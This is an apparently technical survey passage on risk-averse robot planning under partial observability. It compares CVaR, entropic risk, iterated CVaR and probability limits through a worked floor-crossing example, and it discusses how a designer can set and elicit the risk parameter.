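Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity on the grounds that scaling every cost only changes the units, but a designer can handle a change of units by rescaling $\gamma$. If every cost instead really becomes 100 times as large, a CVaR planner keeps the same plan, while an exponential planner with the same $\gamma$ becomes more cautious. An owner who can afford to lose 20 but would go bankrupt at 2,000 has good reason to want that caution.

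It is also debatable whether a risk measure should be subadditive. Suppose two robots cross the same floor, so that they both break through or neither does. At $\gamma=0.1$, their joint entropic risk is 13.58, nearly twice the 7.00 for two robots on independent floors. CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ is also higher for the shared floor, 40 against 21.95, but the joint CVaR never exceeds the sum of the robots' separate CVaRs. If two simultaneous accidents are worse than two separate ones, perhaps because one robot was supposed to rescue the other, entropic risk is the better measure.

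Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that the conditions about adding costs always apply. For example, a humanoid robot's cost may combine a penalty for leaning with a penalty for looking away from a target. The robot can't stay upright and watch the target as separate tasks, so it is unclear what a separate deposit for each would mean.

Every measure that meets all six conditions is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of $\alpha$. A designer can therefore combine average performance with performance in the worst outcomes. With a weight of 90% on the mean and 10% on the CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$, the scores are 3.76 for crossing, 2.71 for scanning and 3 for the detour, so the robot chooses scanning, which has the lowest score.

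### Plans that the agent later abandons

Suppose two plans have the same cost at the current step, and one is certain to rank at least as high as the other at the next step. A time-consistent risk measure also ranks that plan at least as high now. CVaR of the total cost is not time-consistent.

For example, suppose an inspector gives the robot a free report as accurate as the scan, and the detour costs 10. With $\alpha=0.1$, the robot compares its plans before the report arrives. Always taking the detour has a CVaR of 10. Following the report has a CVaR of 10.5, because the worst tenth of runs consists of detours at 10 and a few accidents at 20. The robot therefore plans to take the detour whatever the report says. But if the report is "sound", the CVaR of crossing is 2.10, so a robot that replans after reading it will cross.

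The original plan is hard to defend in any case. Following the report has an average cost of 2.36, compared with 10 for always taking the detour, but CVaR excludes nearly all of this saving because it falls outside the worst tenth of runs.

A planner with exponential utility has no such reversal if costs are undiscounted, because applying the entropic risk measure step by step gives the same result as applying it to the total cost. With hidden states, the agent needs to remember only the reweighted belief and the step number.

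Optimizing the CVaR of the total cost takes more memory. Using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the planner can fix $w$, find the policy with the lowest expected value of $\max(0,C-w)$, and repeat this for other values of $w$. Each round is a risk-sensitive POMDP with a piecewise-linear utility function, so the agent must track the joint distribution of state and past cost and remember the chosen $w$. In the inspector example, the best $w$ is 10. A robot that keeps $w=10$ takes the detour even after a report of "sound", because only crossing could cost more than 10.

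The entropic risk loses its advantage when it is applied only to uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that see the state but don't know these probabilities. The planner averages over ordinary chance and applies a risk measure to the remaining uncertainty. They prove that, among measures that are monotone and depend only on the distribution, only the worst case, the best case and the average allow step-by-step planning with the state alone. With CVaR or the entropic risk, the planner has to enlarge the state, optimise the policy directly or apply the measure afresh at each step.

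### Applying CVaR at every step

Iterated CVaR takes the last of these routes:

$$C_0+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(C_1+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C_2+\dots\big)\Big)$$

Each inner CVaR uses what the agent will know at that point. Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty*, bring this to POMDPs for coherent measures in general. For CVaR, their rule for computing values is

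$$V(b)=\min_a\Big\{\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a)+\beta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(b')\big]\Big\}$$

where $b'$ is the next belief, which is random because the observation is. The agent needs to remember only its ordinary belief, and it has no reason to abandon its plan. In the inspector example, it intends from the start to cross after a report of "sound", and does so.

The drawback of iterated CVaR is that $\alpha$ no longer describes the tail of the total cost. Suppose the robot crosses ten floors, each weak with an independent probability of 5%, and sees each cost as it arises. The worst 5% of runs have an average total cost of 52.8. Iterated CVaR with $\alpha=0.05$ gives 200, the total cost when all ten floors are weak, although the probability of that happening is about 1 in ten trillion. To get 52.8, the designer would have to set $\alpha$ to about 0.22, and a mission of a different length would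 need a different value.

Iterated CVaR can also be slightly lower than the CVaR of the total cost. At $\alpha=0.5$, the scanning plan has an iterated CVaR of 2.72 if the planner counts the cost of crossing only after the robot has seen the outcome, compared with 2.75 for the total. Majumdar and Pavone recommend step-by-step measures for sequences of decisions but concede that these measures are harder to interpret than a measure of the total.

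A consistent plan can still be hard to compute. Ahmadi and colleagues note that finding the best policy is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, even without risk aversion. They therefore look for a controller with a fixed number of memory states. After each observation, the controller draws its next memory state and its action from a table of probabilities. With 100 hidden states and 5 memory states, the world and the controller together form a Markov chain of 500 states, which a computer can evaluate.

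The algorithm then improves the table by convex optimisation and can add memory states up to a set limit. It minimises an upper bound on the iterated risk, so its controllers may be worse than the best policy. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) also designs finite-memory controllers for POMDPs this way.

### Which uncertainty the measure covers

Ahmadi and colleagues' rule averages the immediate cost over the belief, so its CVaR covers only uncertainty about future beliefs, while Pariente and Indelman's per-step CVaR covers only uncertainty about the present state. The table compares both with the CVaR of the actual total cost. The detour scores 3 under every measure.

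| Measure | Cross, $\alpha=0.5$ | Scan, $\alpha=0.5$ | Cross, $\alpha=0.05$ | Scan, $\alpha=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total cost | 2.90 | 2.75 | 20 | 5.70 |
| Iterated CVaR over future beliefs | 1.95 | 2.64 | 1.95 | 4.00 |
| CVaR of each step's cost | 2.90 | 2.47 | 20 | 4.18 |

With iterated CVaR over future beliefs, the robot crosses at every $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ even makes scanning look worse, because a scan can return a bad result. Crossing without scanning gives the robot no new information until after the accident penalty has been averaged into the calculation. The designer can avoid this by applying the penalty one step later, after the robot has noticed that it fell. Crossing then scores 2.90 and 20, as in the other two rows.

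### What the 2026 planners achieved

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* addresses the risk of the whole run, though with each step's cost averaged over the belief. It speeds up the evaluation of a given plan by replacing a slow model of the sensors with a simpler one and bounding the error. Suppose the two models never disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ about the probability that the total stays below any given level. The true CVaR is then at most

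$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,C_{\max}$$

where the CVaR on the right comes from the simpler model and $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible total. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\alpha$, the bound is just $C_{\max}$.

In each of three simulated tasks, the bounds distinguished a safe sequence of actions from a dangerous one. Computing them was 20.9, 8.9 and 7.6 times as fast as using the full sensor model, and about 5 times as fast for a policy from a trained neural network. The method ranks plans but doesn't search for them, so it doesn't itself reduce average performance.

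In one task, a laser-tag chase, the ranking was right, but the guarantee gave it little support. Here $\varepsilon$ was about 0.52 and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the upper bound was the highest total among the simulated runs, and the theorem guarantees such a bound with a probability of less than one half.

*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* targets the risk of reaching bad future beliefs. It adapts three planners by replacing the average value of the next beliefs with the CVaR of those values. The first, sparse sampling, tries every action and simulates a fixed number of next beliefs for each. The other two, PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, are tree searches that can handle continuous observations. PFT-DPW simulates whole beliefs, while POMCPOW simulates individual states and builds beliefs from them.

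The experiments covered two tasks, with 200 runs per planner, $\alpha=0.1$ and four seconds of planning per step. In laser tag, iterated CVaR fell by 17% with POMCPOW and by 37% with PFT-DPW. In a navigation task where position readings are accurate only in certain places, it fell by 35% and 51% respectively. These scores were estimated by sampling five next beliefs at a time, three steps deep. At $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate is the worst of the five, and there is a 59% chance that none of them comes from the worst tenth. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing planners than as measurements of risk.

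The theoretical guarantees for iterated CVaR weaken rapidly as runs get longer, because an estimation error can grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$ at every step. For three steps, one factor in the error bound is 6 at $\alpha=1$ and 123 at $\alpha=0.1$. For ten steps, the same factor is 55 at $\alpha=1$ and about 1.2 billion at $\alpha=0.1$.

Pariente and Indelman's per-step method avoids this growth. The planner computes each step's CVaR directly from that step's sampled belief, so the error from simulating future beliefs doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The factor $1/\alpha$ enters only once, from approximating the true belief with samples.

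They compared all three kinds of objective in four simulated tasks, with 500 runs per planner and $\alpha=0.1$. The table gives the results for POMCPOW, with returns restated as costs. These totals use costs averaged over the belief.

| Task | Objective | Dangerous encounters per run | Average total cost | Average over the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Expected cost | 2.28 | 104.1 | 451.9 |
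| | Iterated CVaR | 0.31 | 21.1 | 76.6 |
| | Per-step CVaR | 0.45 | 23.3 | 86.2 |
| Pushing an object | Expected cost | 2.79 | 12.2 | 44.9 |
| | Iterated CVaR | 2.18 | 12.5 | 33.1 |
| | Per-step CVaR | 1.66 | 13.9 | 22.4 |
| Laser tag | Expected cost | 4.03 | 1.0 | 83.2 |
| | Iterated CVaR | 0.02 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| | Per-step CVaR | 0.04 | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| Pac-Man | Expected cost | 0.90 | 9.6 | 67.6 |
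| | Iterated CVaR | 0.63 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| | Per-step CVaR | 0.57 | 14.5 | 45.5 |

With POMCPOW, both CVaR objectives reduced dangerous encounters in every task. With PFT-DPW, the per-step method did so too, but iterated CVaR raised them from 2.83 to 3.60 per run in the pushing task and made almost no difference in Pac-Man (0.76 against 0.73). Over the worst tenth of runs, the per-step method gave the best results in all four tasks with PFT-DPW, but with POMCPOW iterated CVaR did better in three, though only marginally in laser tag. Pariente and Indelman's claim that their per-step method was best in all four therefore holds only with PFT-DPW.

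Greater safety sometimes came with much worse task performance. In Pac-Man, the per-step method raised the average cost by about half with POMCPOW, and from 5.2 to 14.3 with PFT-DPW. In the pushing task with POMCPOW, the average cost barely changed, but the robot reached its goal in only 33% of runs, down from 64%. The object's route passed close to an obstacle, and the planner often made a long detour or gave up. Iterated CVaR reduced collisions less than the per-step method did, but the robot reached its goal in 71% of runs.

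In the navigation result, the planner meant to minimise expected cost had an average cost more than four times that of the risk-averse planners. A planner that truly minimised expected cost could not have a higher average than the others, so the ordinary search must have been far from its own optimum. Some of the improvement therefore came from better search rather than from risk aversion. Tuning probably contributed, because the researchers tuned every planner to minimise the per-step CVaR score, which only one of the objectives targets.

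The tasks also suited the chosen $\alpha$. In three of them, a dangerous area imposed its penalty with probability 0.1, and CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is the average over exactly the worst 10% of outcomes. In laser tag, each step in such an area earned 10 with probability 0.9 and lost 90 otherwise. The average is zero, so a risk-neutral planner had no reason to avoid the area, while the CVaR was the full loss of 90. If the loss had been 900 with probability 0.01, the CVaR would have been 81, so the planner would have treated the area as slightly less dangerous even though the possible loss was ten times as large.

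## Why is the degree of risk aversion hard to set?

How cautious a given value of the risk parameter $\gamma$ makes the robot depends on the rest of the model. At $\gamma=0.1$ the robot scans the floor before crossing, but the same value can make it reckless or timid if the unit of cost changes, the cost of an accident is revised, or the floor comes later in a discounted run. A high $\gamma$ can also make the plan depend on probabilities too small to estimate, and people's answers about small gambles are a poor guide to how they would treat large ones. Probability limits and CVaR levels avoid some of these problems but have others.

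### The unit of cost

The exponent in $e^{\gamma C}$ must be a pure number, so $\gamma$ has the unit "per unit of cost". If the costs of the floor are in hours, $\gamma=0.1$ means 0.1 per hour. An engineer who converts the costs to minutes but leaves $\gamma$ at 0.1 effectively sets it to 6 per hour. The robot would then accept a sure cost of up to 19.5 hours to avoid crossing, instead of 3.5. If the engineer converted the costs to days instead, $\gamma$ would be about 0.004 per hour, and the robot would cross without scanning.

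Marthe and colleagues point out that planners typically normalise rewards, which eases the problem. But normalising can also hide it. Suppose the planner divides every cost by the largest single cost in the model, which is 20, and the designer finds that $\gamma=2$ makes the robot scan. Someone then adds a possible fire in another part of the building, at a cost of 100. The planner now divides by 100, so $\gamma=2$ amounts to 0.02 on the original scale, down from 0.1, and the robot crosses without scanning even though the floor hasn't changed.

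The conversion is easy to get backwards. If rewards have a range of width $w$, rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 requires multiplying the risk parameter by $w$. Mortensen and Talebi derive this correctly, but they divide by $w$ in the sentence that introduces the derivation. With a width of 20 and an original parameter of 0.1, a programmer who copied that sentence would set the new parameter to 0.005 instead of 2. This 400-fold error would leave the robot practically risk-neutral.

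A CVaR level and a limit on the probability of failure have no unit, so they don't have this problem. A limit on an expected amount does have a unit, but the unit is obvious. An engineer who changes hours to minutes will probably notice that a limit of 5 hours of repairs has to become 300 minutes, but few people know intuitively what a risk aversion of 0.1 per hour should become.

### The cost of an accident

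Even with fixed units, $\gamma$ means little until the designer has assigned a cost to the worst outcome. The table shows how the robot's choice depends on both $\gamma$ and that cost.

| Cost of breaking through | Crosses if $\gamma$ is below | Takes the detour if $\gamma$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.266 | 0.487 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.174 |
| 50 | Never crosses | 0.039 |
| 100 | Never crosses | 0.007 |

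The robot scans at values between these two. Raising the cost of breaking through from 20 to 100 lowers the $\gamma$ at which it gives up scanning by a factor of about 24, so dividing $\gamma$ by five to match the fivefold increase in cost is not nearly enough. At $\gamma=0.1$ and a cost of 100, the robot would accept a sure cost of up to 48 to avoid the scanning plan, whose average cost is 2.78.

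The cost of an accident is often the least certain number in the model. At $\gamma=0.1$, the robot scans only if the cost of breaking through is between 15.2 and 28.6, so an estimate that is off by half in either direction changes the plan. A risk-neutral robot scans over a wider range of costs, from 29.4 to 145.

This also makes it easy to count the same worry twice. One engineer may raise the cost of a collapse from 20 to 50 "to be safe", and another may later raise $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1 for the same reason. Either change alone makes the robot scan, but both together make it take the detour. Someone who only watches the robot scan can't tell which change caused it.

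CVaR has a milder form of the problem because it is linear in the cost of an accident. With a cost of 20, the robot takes the detour if $\alpha$ is below 0.375, and with a cost of 100 it does so if $\alpha$ is below 0.775. The boundary roughly doubles, but that is still enough to switch a robot with $\alpha=0.5$ from scanning to the detour. A 1% limit on the chance of breaking through leads to scanning at both costs. (If the planner replaces the limit with a penalty, the choice again depends on a price.)

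### Caution that fades with time

When the planner discounts costs by a factor $\beta$ per step, the robot's effective risk aversion at step $n$ is $\gamma\beta^n$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=0.95$, the robot scans a floor it reaches at the start. By step 17 its effective risk aversion is 0.042, and from about then on it crosses without scanning, if we ignore the slight discounting during the passage. Discounting shrinks the costs of the detour and of an accident by the same factor, but all the costs are now small compared with the scale over which the utility function curves. The robot therefore becomes less averse to the risk, even though the floor is no safer.

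A higher starting value doesn't solve this. The robot would scan at step 50 only if $\gamma$ started at 0.57 or more, but the robot would then take the detour at the start. No value makes it scan for more than about 27 steps in a row.

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, give an example in which an agent plays a series of lotteries with a prize of 7. Before each lottery, it can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, play for free with a 50% chance, or accept 1 and play with a 20% chance. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a risk parameter of 1, the agent's best plan is to accept 1 in each of the first four lotteries and pay 1 in all the rest. This plan is worth 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best plan that makes the same choice every time.

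They also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal plan eventually settles permanently on one rule, which is also optimal for a risk-neutral planner. So however high the designer sets $\gamma$, a long enough run ends in risk-neutral behaviour, except that risk aversion can still break ties. The theorem applies to agents that see the state, and it can fail with infinitely many states. A POMDP has infinitely many possible beliefs, so the result doesn't automatically carry over, although $\gamma\beta^n$ shrinks in the same way.

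The designer could instead have the robot replan at every step with the original $\gamma$. Its caution then stays constant, but it may abandon its plans only because time has passed, as it did with the floor ten steps away. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) gives a similar example with a discount factor of 0.92 a year and a $\gamma$ of 0.001 per dollar. Today the agent would rather face a 10% chance of a \$2,000 bill in two years than a 30% chance of a \$1,000 bill in one year. Just before the first year ends, with no news about either bill, it would rather face the risk of the \$1,000 bill.

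*Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows more generally that entropic risk is time-consistent if its parameter stays the same from one step to the next. An agent that returns to the original $\gamma$ at every step doesn't meet this condition, because its parameter rises when measured in today's dollars. In Osogami's example, 0.001 per dollar next year equals 0.00109 per dollar today.

Risk aversion under CVaR doesn't fade in this way. Multiplying every remaining cost by $\beta^n$ multiplies every CVaR by the same factor, so a robot that considers one floor in isolation makes the same choice at any step. CVaR of the total cost is inconsistent over time for a different reason, as in the example of the free inspection report. A limit on the probability of failure is also unaffected, unless the designer discounts failures as well as costs. With $\beta=0.95$, a 1% limit on discounted failures would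 allow the robot to cross without scanning from step 32, because a 5% risk then counts as 0.97%.

### Recursive entropic risk

To keep $\gamma$ fixed without breaking plans, the planner can apply the entropic risk afresh at each step. For an agent that sees the state, the two rules look almost the same. If the planner applies the exponential to the whole discounted total, the lowest achievable certainty equivalent satisfies

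$$V_\gamma(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\beta\,\rho_{\beta\gamma}\big(V_{\beta\gamma}(s')\big)\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the random next state. The recursive version is

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\beta\,\rho_{\gamma}\big(V(s')\big)\Big\}$$

The risk parameter shrinks with each later step under the first rule but stays constant under the second, recursive rule. The robot can therefore use a single decision rule for the whole run under the recursive rule, scanning at step 17 and at step 1,000 just as it does at the start. Hansen and Sargent (2014), in *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use this kind of recursion to add discounting to Jacobson's linear control problem.

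However, the recursive value is generally not the certainty equivalent of the discounted total cost. It also depends on when the agent learns things, even if it can't act on the news. Suppose the robot must cross the floor at step 10, with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=0.95$. If it finds out whether the floor is weak only by crossing, the recursive value today is 2.10. If someone tells it at step 1, the value is 1.64. The robot would therefore accept up to 0.46 in extra cost for information that it can't use. Under the whole-run rule, the value is 1.61 in both cases. Marthe and colleagues find recursive measures harder to interpret because two plans with the same distribution of total costs can have different values.

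Hidden states cause further trouble. Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, argues that Hansen and Sargent's recursion can't accommodate an agent that sees the state imperfectly, and proposes moving the discount factor inside the exponential:

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma\beta V(s')}\big]\Big\}$$

The same paper acknowledges in a footnote that the two recursions are equivalent, with Vitale's $\gamma$ corresponding to $\beta\gamma$ in the other. The disagreement is therefore about how to extend the rule to hidden states, not about the attitude to risk.

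Neither form includes past costs. This is harmless if the agent knows what costs it has incurred, but a hidden past cost can be linked to the state. For example, the robot with hidden suspension damage would scan under a recursion over ordinary beliefs, but it would take the detour under the exponential of the undiscounted total. A designer who chooses the recursive form to keep caution from fading must accept that the robot will ignore hidden losses it may already have incurred.

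### Probabilities too small to estimate

Under exponential utility, an outcome with probability $p$ and cost $D$ contributes $pe^{\gamma D}$ to the expected utility. The outcome therefore matters unless $p$ is well below $e^{-\gamma D}$, which can be extremely small. The next table gives the probabilities of a weak floor at which the robot changes its plan.

| Cost of breaking through | $\gamma=0$: crosses below | $\gamma=0$: detours above | $\gamma=0.1$: crosses below | $\gamma=0.1$: detours above |
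|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7% | 22.9% | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 7.0% | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 1,901 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 240 | 1 in $2\times10^{83}$ | 1 in $4\times10^{82}$ |

At a cost of 20, the exponential planner is hardly stricter than the risk-neutral one, because $\gamma D$ is only 2. At a cost of 100, the designer would need to know whether weak floors are as rare as 1 in 137,000. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to inspect about 410,000 floors without finding a weak one. About 220 inspections would be enough to show that crossing is the best plan for the risk-neutral planner.

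The bottom row is absurd. No inspection, sensor model or expert could justify a probability of 1 in $10^{83}$, so in practice the plan depends on whether the modeller wrote down zero or some tiny positive number. With zero, the certainty equivalent of crossing is 1. With one in a trillion, it is about 1,625. (If the length of a run has no limit, the expected utility may even be infinite.)

The same sensitivity makes $\gamma$ expensive when the agent has to learn the probabilities. Mortensen and Talebi study this for recursive entropic risk, with visible states, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a simulator that can produce a sample from any state. They prove that in the worst case the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to

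$$\frac{e^{\gamma/(1-\beta)}}{\gamma^2}$$

With $\beta=0.95$, doubling $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 1 multiplies this lower bound by about 5,500. The original guarantee for the algorithm was much weaker, with twice the exponent. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) analyses the same algorithm more carefully and removes the extra factor of two from the exponent, so the exponential growth is a property of the problem rather than the algorithm.

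A robot that has to avoid accidents can't try every dangerous action thousands of times, so it may have to learn from old records. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case when learning from records too. The records must also cover the situations that the best plan would lead to. Both results are for visible states, but a problem with visible states is a special case of a POMDP, so hidden states can't make the worst case any easier.

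These are worst cases, and a particular problem may need far less data. Still, they are a reason for the designer to check $\gamma$ multiplied by the largest plausible total cost before looking at $\gamma$ alone. Ordinary records may be good enough if this product is around 2, as on the original floor, but if it is 10 or more, the plan may depend on events that nobody has observed.

CVaR limits this sensitivity because it multiplies the weight of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$ the limit is 20, so an accident with a probability of one in a trillion has practically no effect unless the loss is enormous. But the limit rises as $\alpha$ falls. Giving full weight to an accident with a probability of 1 in 2,000 requires lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0005, which raises the limit to 2,000.

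A probability limit doesn't magnify errors in the estimated risk. If the planner estimates a 1% risk and the true risk is 2%, the estimate is off by one percentage point however severe the accident is. About 300 trials without a failure support a 1% limit with 95% confidence, though very strict limits need far more trials.

### From small stakes to large ones

An obvious way to set $\gamma$ is to ask the operator about a few simple gambles. Suppose the operator just refuses an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$110. This seems like mild caution. With constant risk aversion, the operator is indifferent when

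$$\tfrac12e^{100\gamma}+\tfrac12e^{-110\gamma}=1$$

so $\gamma$ is about 0.00091 per dollar. An agent with this $\gamma$ also refuses any even gamble with a possible loss above about \$763, whatever the prize. The reason is that even an infinite gain can only reduce the exponential term from 1 to 0. A loss of \$763 raises it from 1 to 2, which exactly cancels the largest benefit that any prize could bring.

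Other concave utility functions of wealth lead to similar absurdities. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this result, known as the calibration theorem, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) illustrates it with many examples. Someone who turns down the \$100/\$110 gamble at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing \$1,000 or gaining any sum. Someone who always refuses to risk \$100 to gain \$101 at even odds must also refuse to risk \$10,000 at those odds for any prize.

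The argument works without a formula for the utility function. Refusing the \$100/\$110 gamble means the dollars won are worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the dollars lost. Since each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, the dollar at the top of this \$210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at the bottom. If the person would refuse the same gamble after becoming \$210 richer, the value of a dollar falls by at least another factor of 10/11, and so on. After a gain of about \$9,000, a dollar is worth less than 2% of what it was at the start, so even huge prizes add very little utility.

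The theorem assumes that the person refuses the small gamble at a wide range of wealth levels. This assumption is debatable for people, but it always holds for a planner with exponential utility, because past costs never affect its choices.

The $\gamma$ of 0.1 in the floor example has the same implications. A robot with this setting declines an even chance of adding one unit of cost or saving 1.11 units, and few people would call that extreme. But it also declines every even gamble that could add more than 6.9 units, however much it might save.

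The designer may get a quite different answer by asking about large stakes instead. Suppose an operator would accept a sure cost of up to about 300 to avoid a 10% chance of a cost of 1,000. This implies a $\gamma$ of about 0.0025, and with that value the robot would cross the original floor without scanning. If the same operator also declines the small gamble, no constant $\gamma$ fits both answers.

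Repeated bets show the same weakness. Rabin discusses an example from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose colleague refused an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$200. Under expected utility, a person who would refuse this bet over a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse 100 such bets taken together. Yet the 100 bets have an expected gain of \$5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

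Similarly, a robot with $\gamma=0.2$ takes the detour on the floor, and it would do so at each of 1,000 independent floors, for a total cost of 3,000. Scanning them all would cost about 2,375, with a standard deviation of 47, so the detours would almost certainly cost more. Yet the certainty equivalent of scanning is 3,260, because the entropic risks of independent floors add up. If the cost of 20 covers all the damage from an accident, $\gamma=0.2$ is very hard to defend for a robot that passes many floors.

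Rabin concludes that curved utility of wealth doesn't explain why people avoid modest risks, and that loss aversion explains it better. Wakker (2019) likewise attributes the paradox to reference dependence, meaning that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. The planner's utility function applies to the total cost and has no such starting point. An operator's refusal of a small gamble may therefore reflect an attitude that $\gamma$ can't represent, and a designer who sets $\gamma$ from that refusal will get a robot that is far too cautious about large costs.

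CVaR extrapolates more gently in one respect, because scaling a gamble up or down doesn't change whether the agent accepts it. An agent that barely refuses an even gamble between losing 100 and gaining 110 has an $\alpha$ of about 0.95, and it will risk 10,000 at the same odds for anything above 11,000. But designers who want safety usually choose a much lower $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.5 or below, only the loss in an even gamble affects CVaR, so the agent refuses to risk even a single unit for any prize, which is more extreme than anything in Rabin's examples.

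A limit on the probability of failure involves no gambles over money, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But the limit ignores the size of the loss, so a limit that an operator chose with cheap repairs in mind may be far too loose for a catastrophe.

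## How can the degree of risk aversion be chosen and checked?

The most dependable way to choose the risk parameter $\gamma$ is to compute the best plan for each of a range of values and pick one by its outcomes, such as average cost and the chance of an accident. A designer can also get a starting value by asking people to choose between gambles, or from records of how people behave, a stated confidence level or an estimate of the model's error. Each of these can lead to the wrong plan, so the designer still has to check how well the chosen value works when the model changes.

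### Asking about gambles

In a standard gamble, the operator compares a sure cost with a gamble between a better and a worse outcome, and adjusts the probability until the two seem equally bad. Suppose the sure cost is 10 hours of work, and the gamble costs 20 hours with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. Under exponential utility, the operator is indifferent when

$$e^{10\gamma}=(1-p)+p\,e^{20\gamma}$$

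This is a quadratic equation in $e^{10\gamma}$. One solution is always $\gamma=0$, and the useful one is

$$\gamma=\frac1{10}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the operator is indifferent at $p=25\%$, then $\gamma=\ln 3/10$, or about 0.110 per hour. With this value and the floor's costs measured in hours, the robot scans. The operator's answer doesn't have to be precise, because any $p$ between about 15% and 39% gives the same plan.

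A second question can still change the result. With $\gamma=0.110$, the operator should accept a sure loss of up to 3.1 hours to avoid a 5% chance of losing 20 hours. If the operator says 6 hours instead, $\gamma$ is 0.188 and the robot takes the detour. If the operator says 1.5 hours, $\gamma$ is 0.041 and the robot crosses without scanning. Both answers are plausible, so the designer should ask several questions. Their stakes should be about as large as those of the mission, because answers about small gambles are a poor guide to answers about large ones.

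Some of the disagreement is noise. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) allows for people who are tired, unsure of their own preferences or nearly indifferent. Its method starts with a finite list of possible risk attitudes, asks the person to choose between two gambles, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each attitude. It then picks the next question based on the answers so far.

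For the robot, the list could be $\gamma=0.02$, 0.1 and 0.25, which lead to crossing, scanning and the detour, respectively. Suppose each value starts with a probability of one third, and the operator's answers match their real preference 80% of the time. The operator first prefers a sure cost of 10 to a 35% chance of 20, which is evidence against 0.02, and then prefers a 15% chance of 20 to the sure cost, which is evidence against 0.25. These answers raise the probability of $\gamma=0.1$ to 67%, and the same answers to two similar questions would raise it to 89%. A method that eliminated a value after one contrary answer could permanently discard the right one.

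Liu and colleagues prove that their method's error shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of questions, and they tested it on simulated agents. Their list of candidates contains distortion riskmetrics, a family that includes CVaR but not entropic risk, so a designer can use the same procedure to choose $\gamma$, but the proof doesn't cover that case. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) also starts from a finite list. In its simulations, the method identified the right candidate much faster with questions designed to separate the remaining candidates than with random questions.

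### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's behaviour to infer what they want. The usual version assumes that people minimise their expected cost, but a risk-sensitive version also estimates their attitude to risk.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, tested this on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front kept going, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. After about a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it.

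The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better than a risk-neutral model for all ten participants. Its error was 2.6% to 22% lower, and about 11% lower on average. The gains were largest for cautious drivers. For the participant with the largest gain, who stayed about six car lengths behind, the chance of braking in the fitted model was between 0.5 and 0.85. The risk-neutral model predicted this driver better in four places, all where the cars were far apart and there was little danger. Singh and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting and too little training data.

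The study infers a coherent risk measure, not $\gamma$. It also can't fully separate caution from a mistaken belief, since a driver who overestimated how often the other car braked would behave in much the same way. Similarly, an operator who always scans the floor may be risk-averse or may assign a larger penalty to a collapse, and one who crosses may tolerate risk or believe that weak floors are very rare. When states are hidden, the observer therefore has to know what the demonstrator believed at the time as well as what they did.

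Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, infer a utility function of the total reward when the rewards are known. They prove that behaviour in one environment is generally consistent with many utility functions, some of which give different predictions in a new environment. Demonstrations in every possible environment would identify the utility function, but nobody can collect them all. Even a few well-chosen demonstrations may be hard to get. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that some informative situations are so risky that people may refuse to take part.

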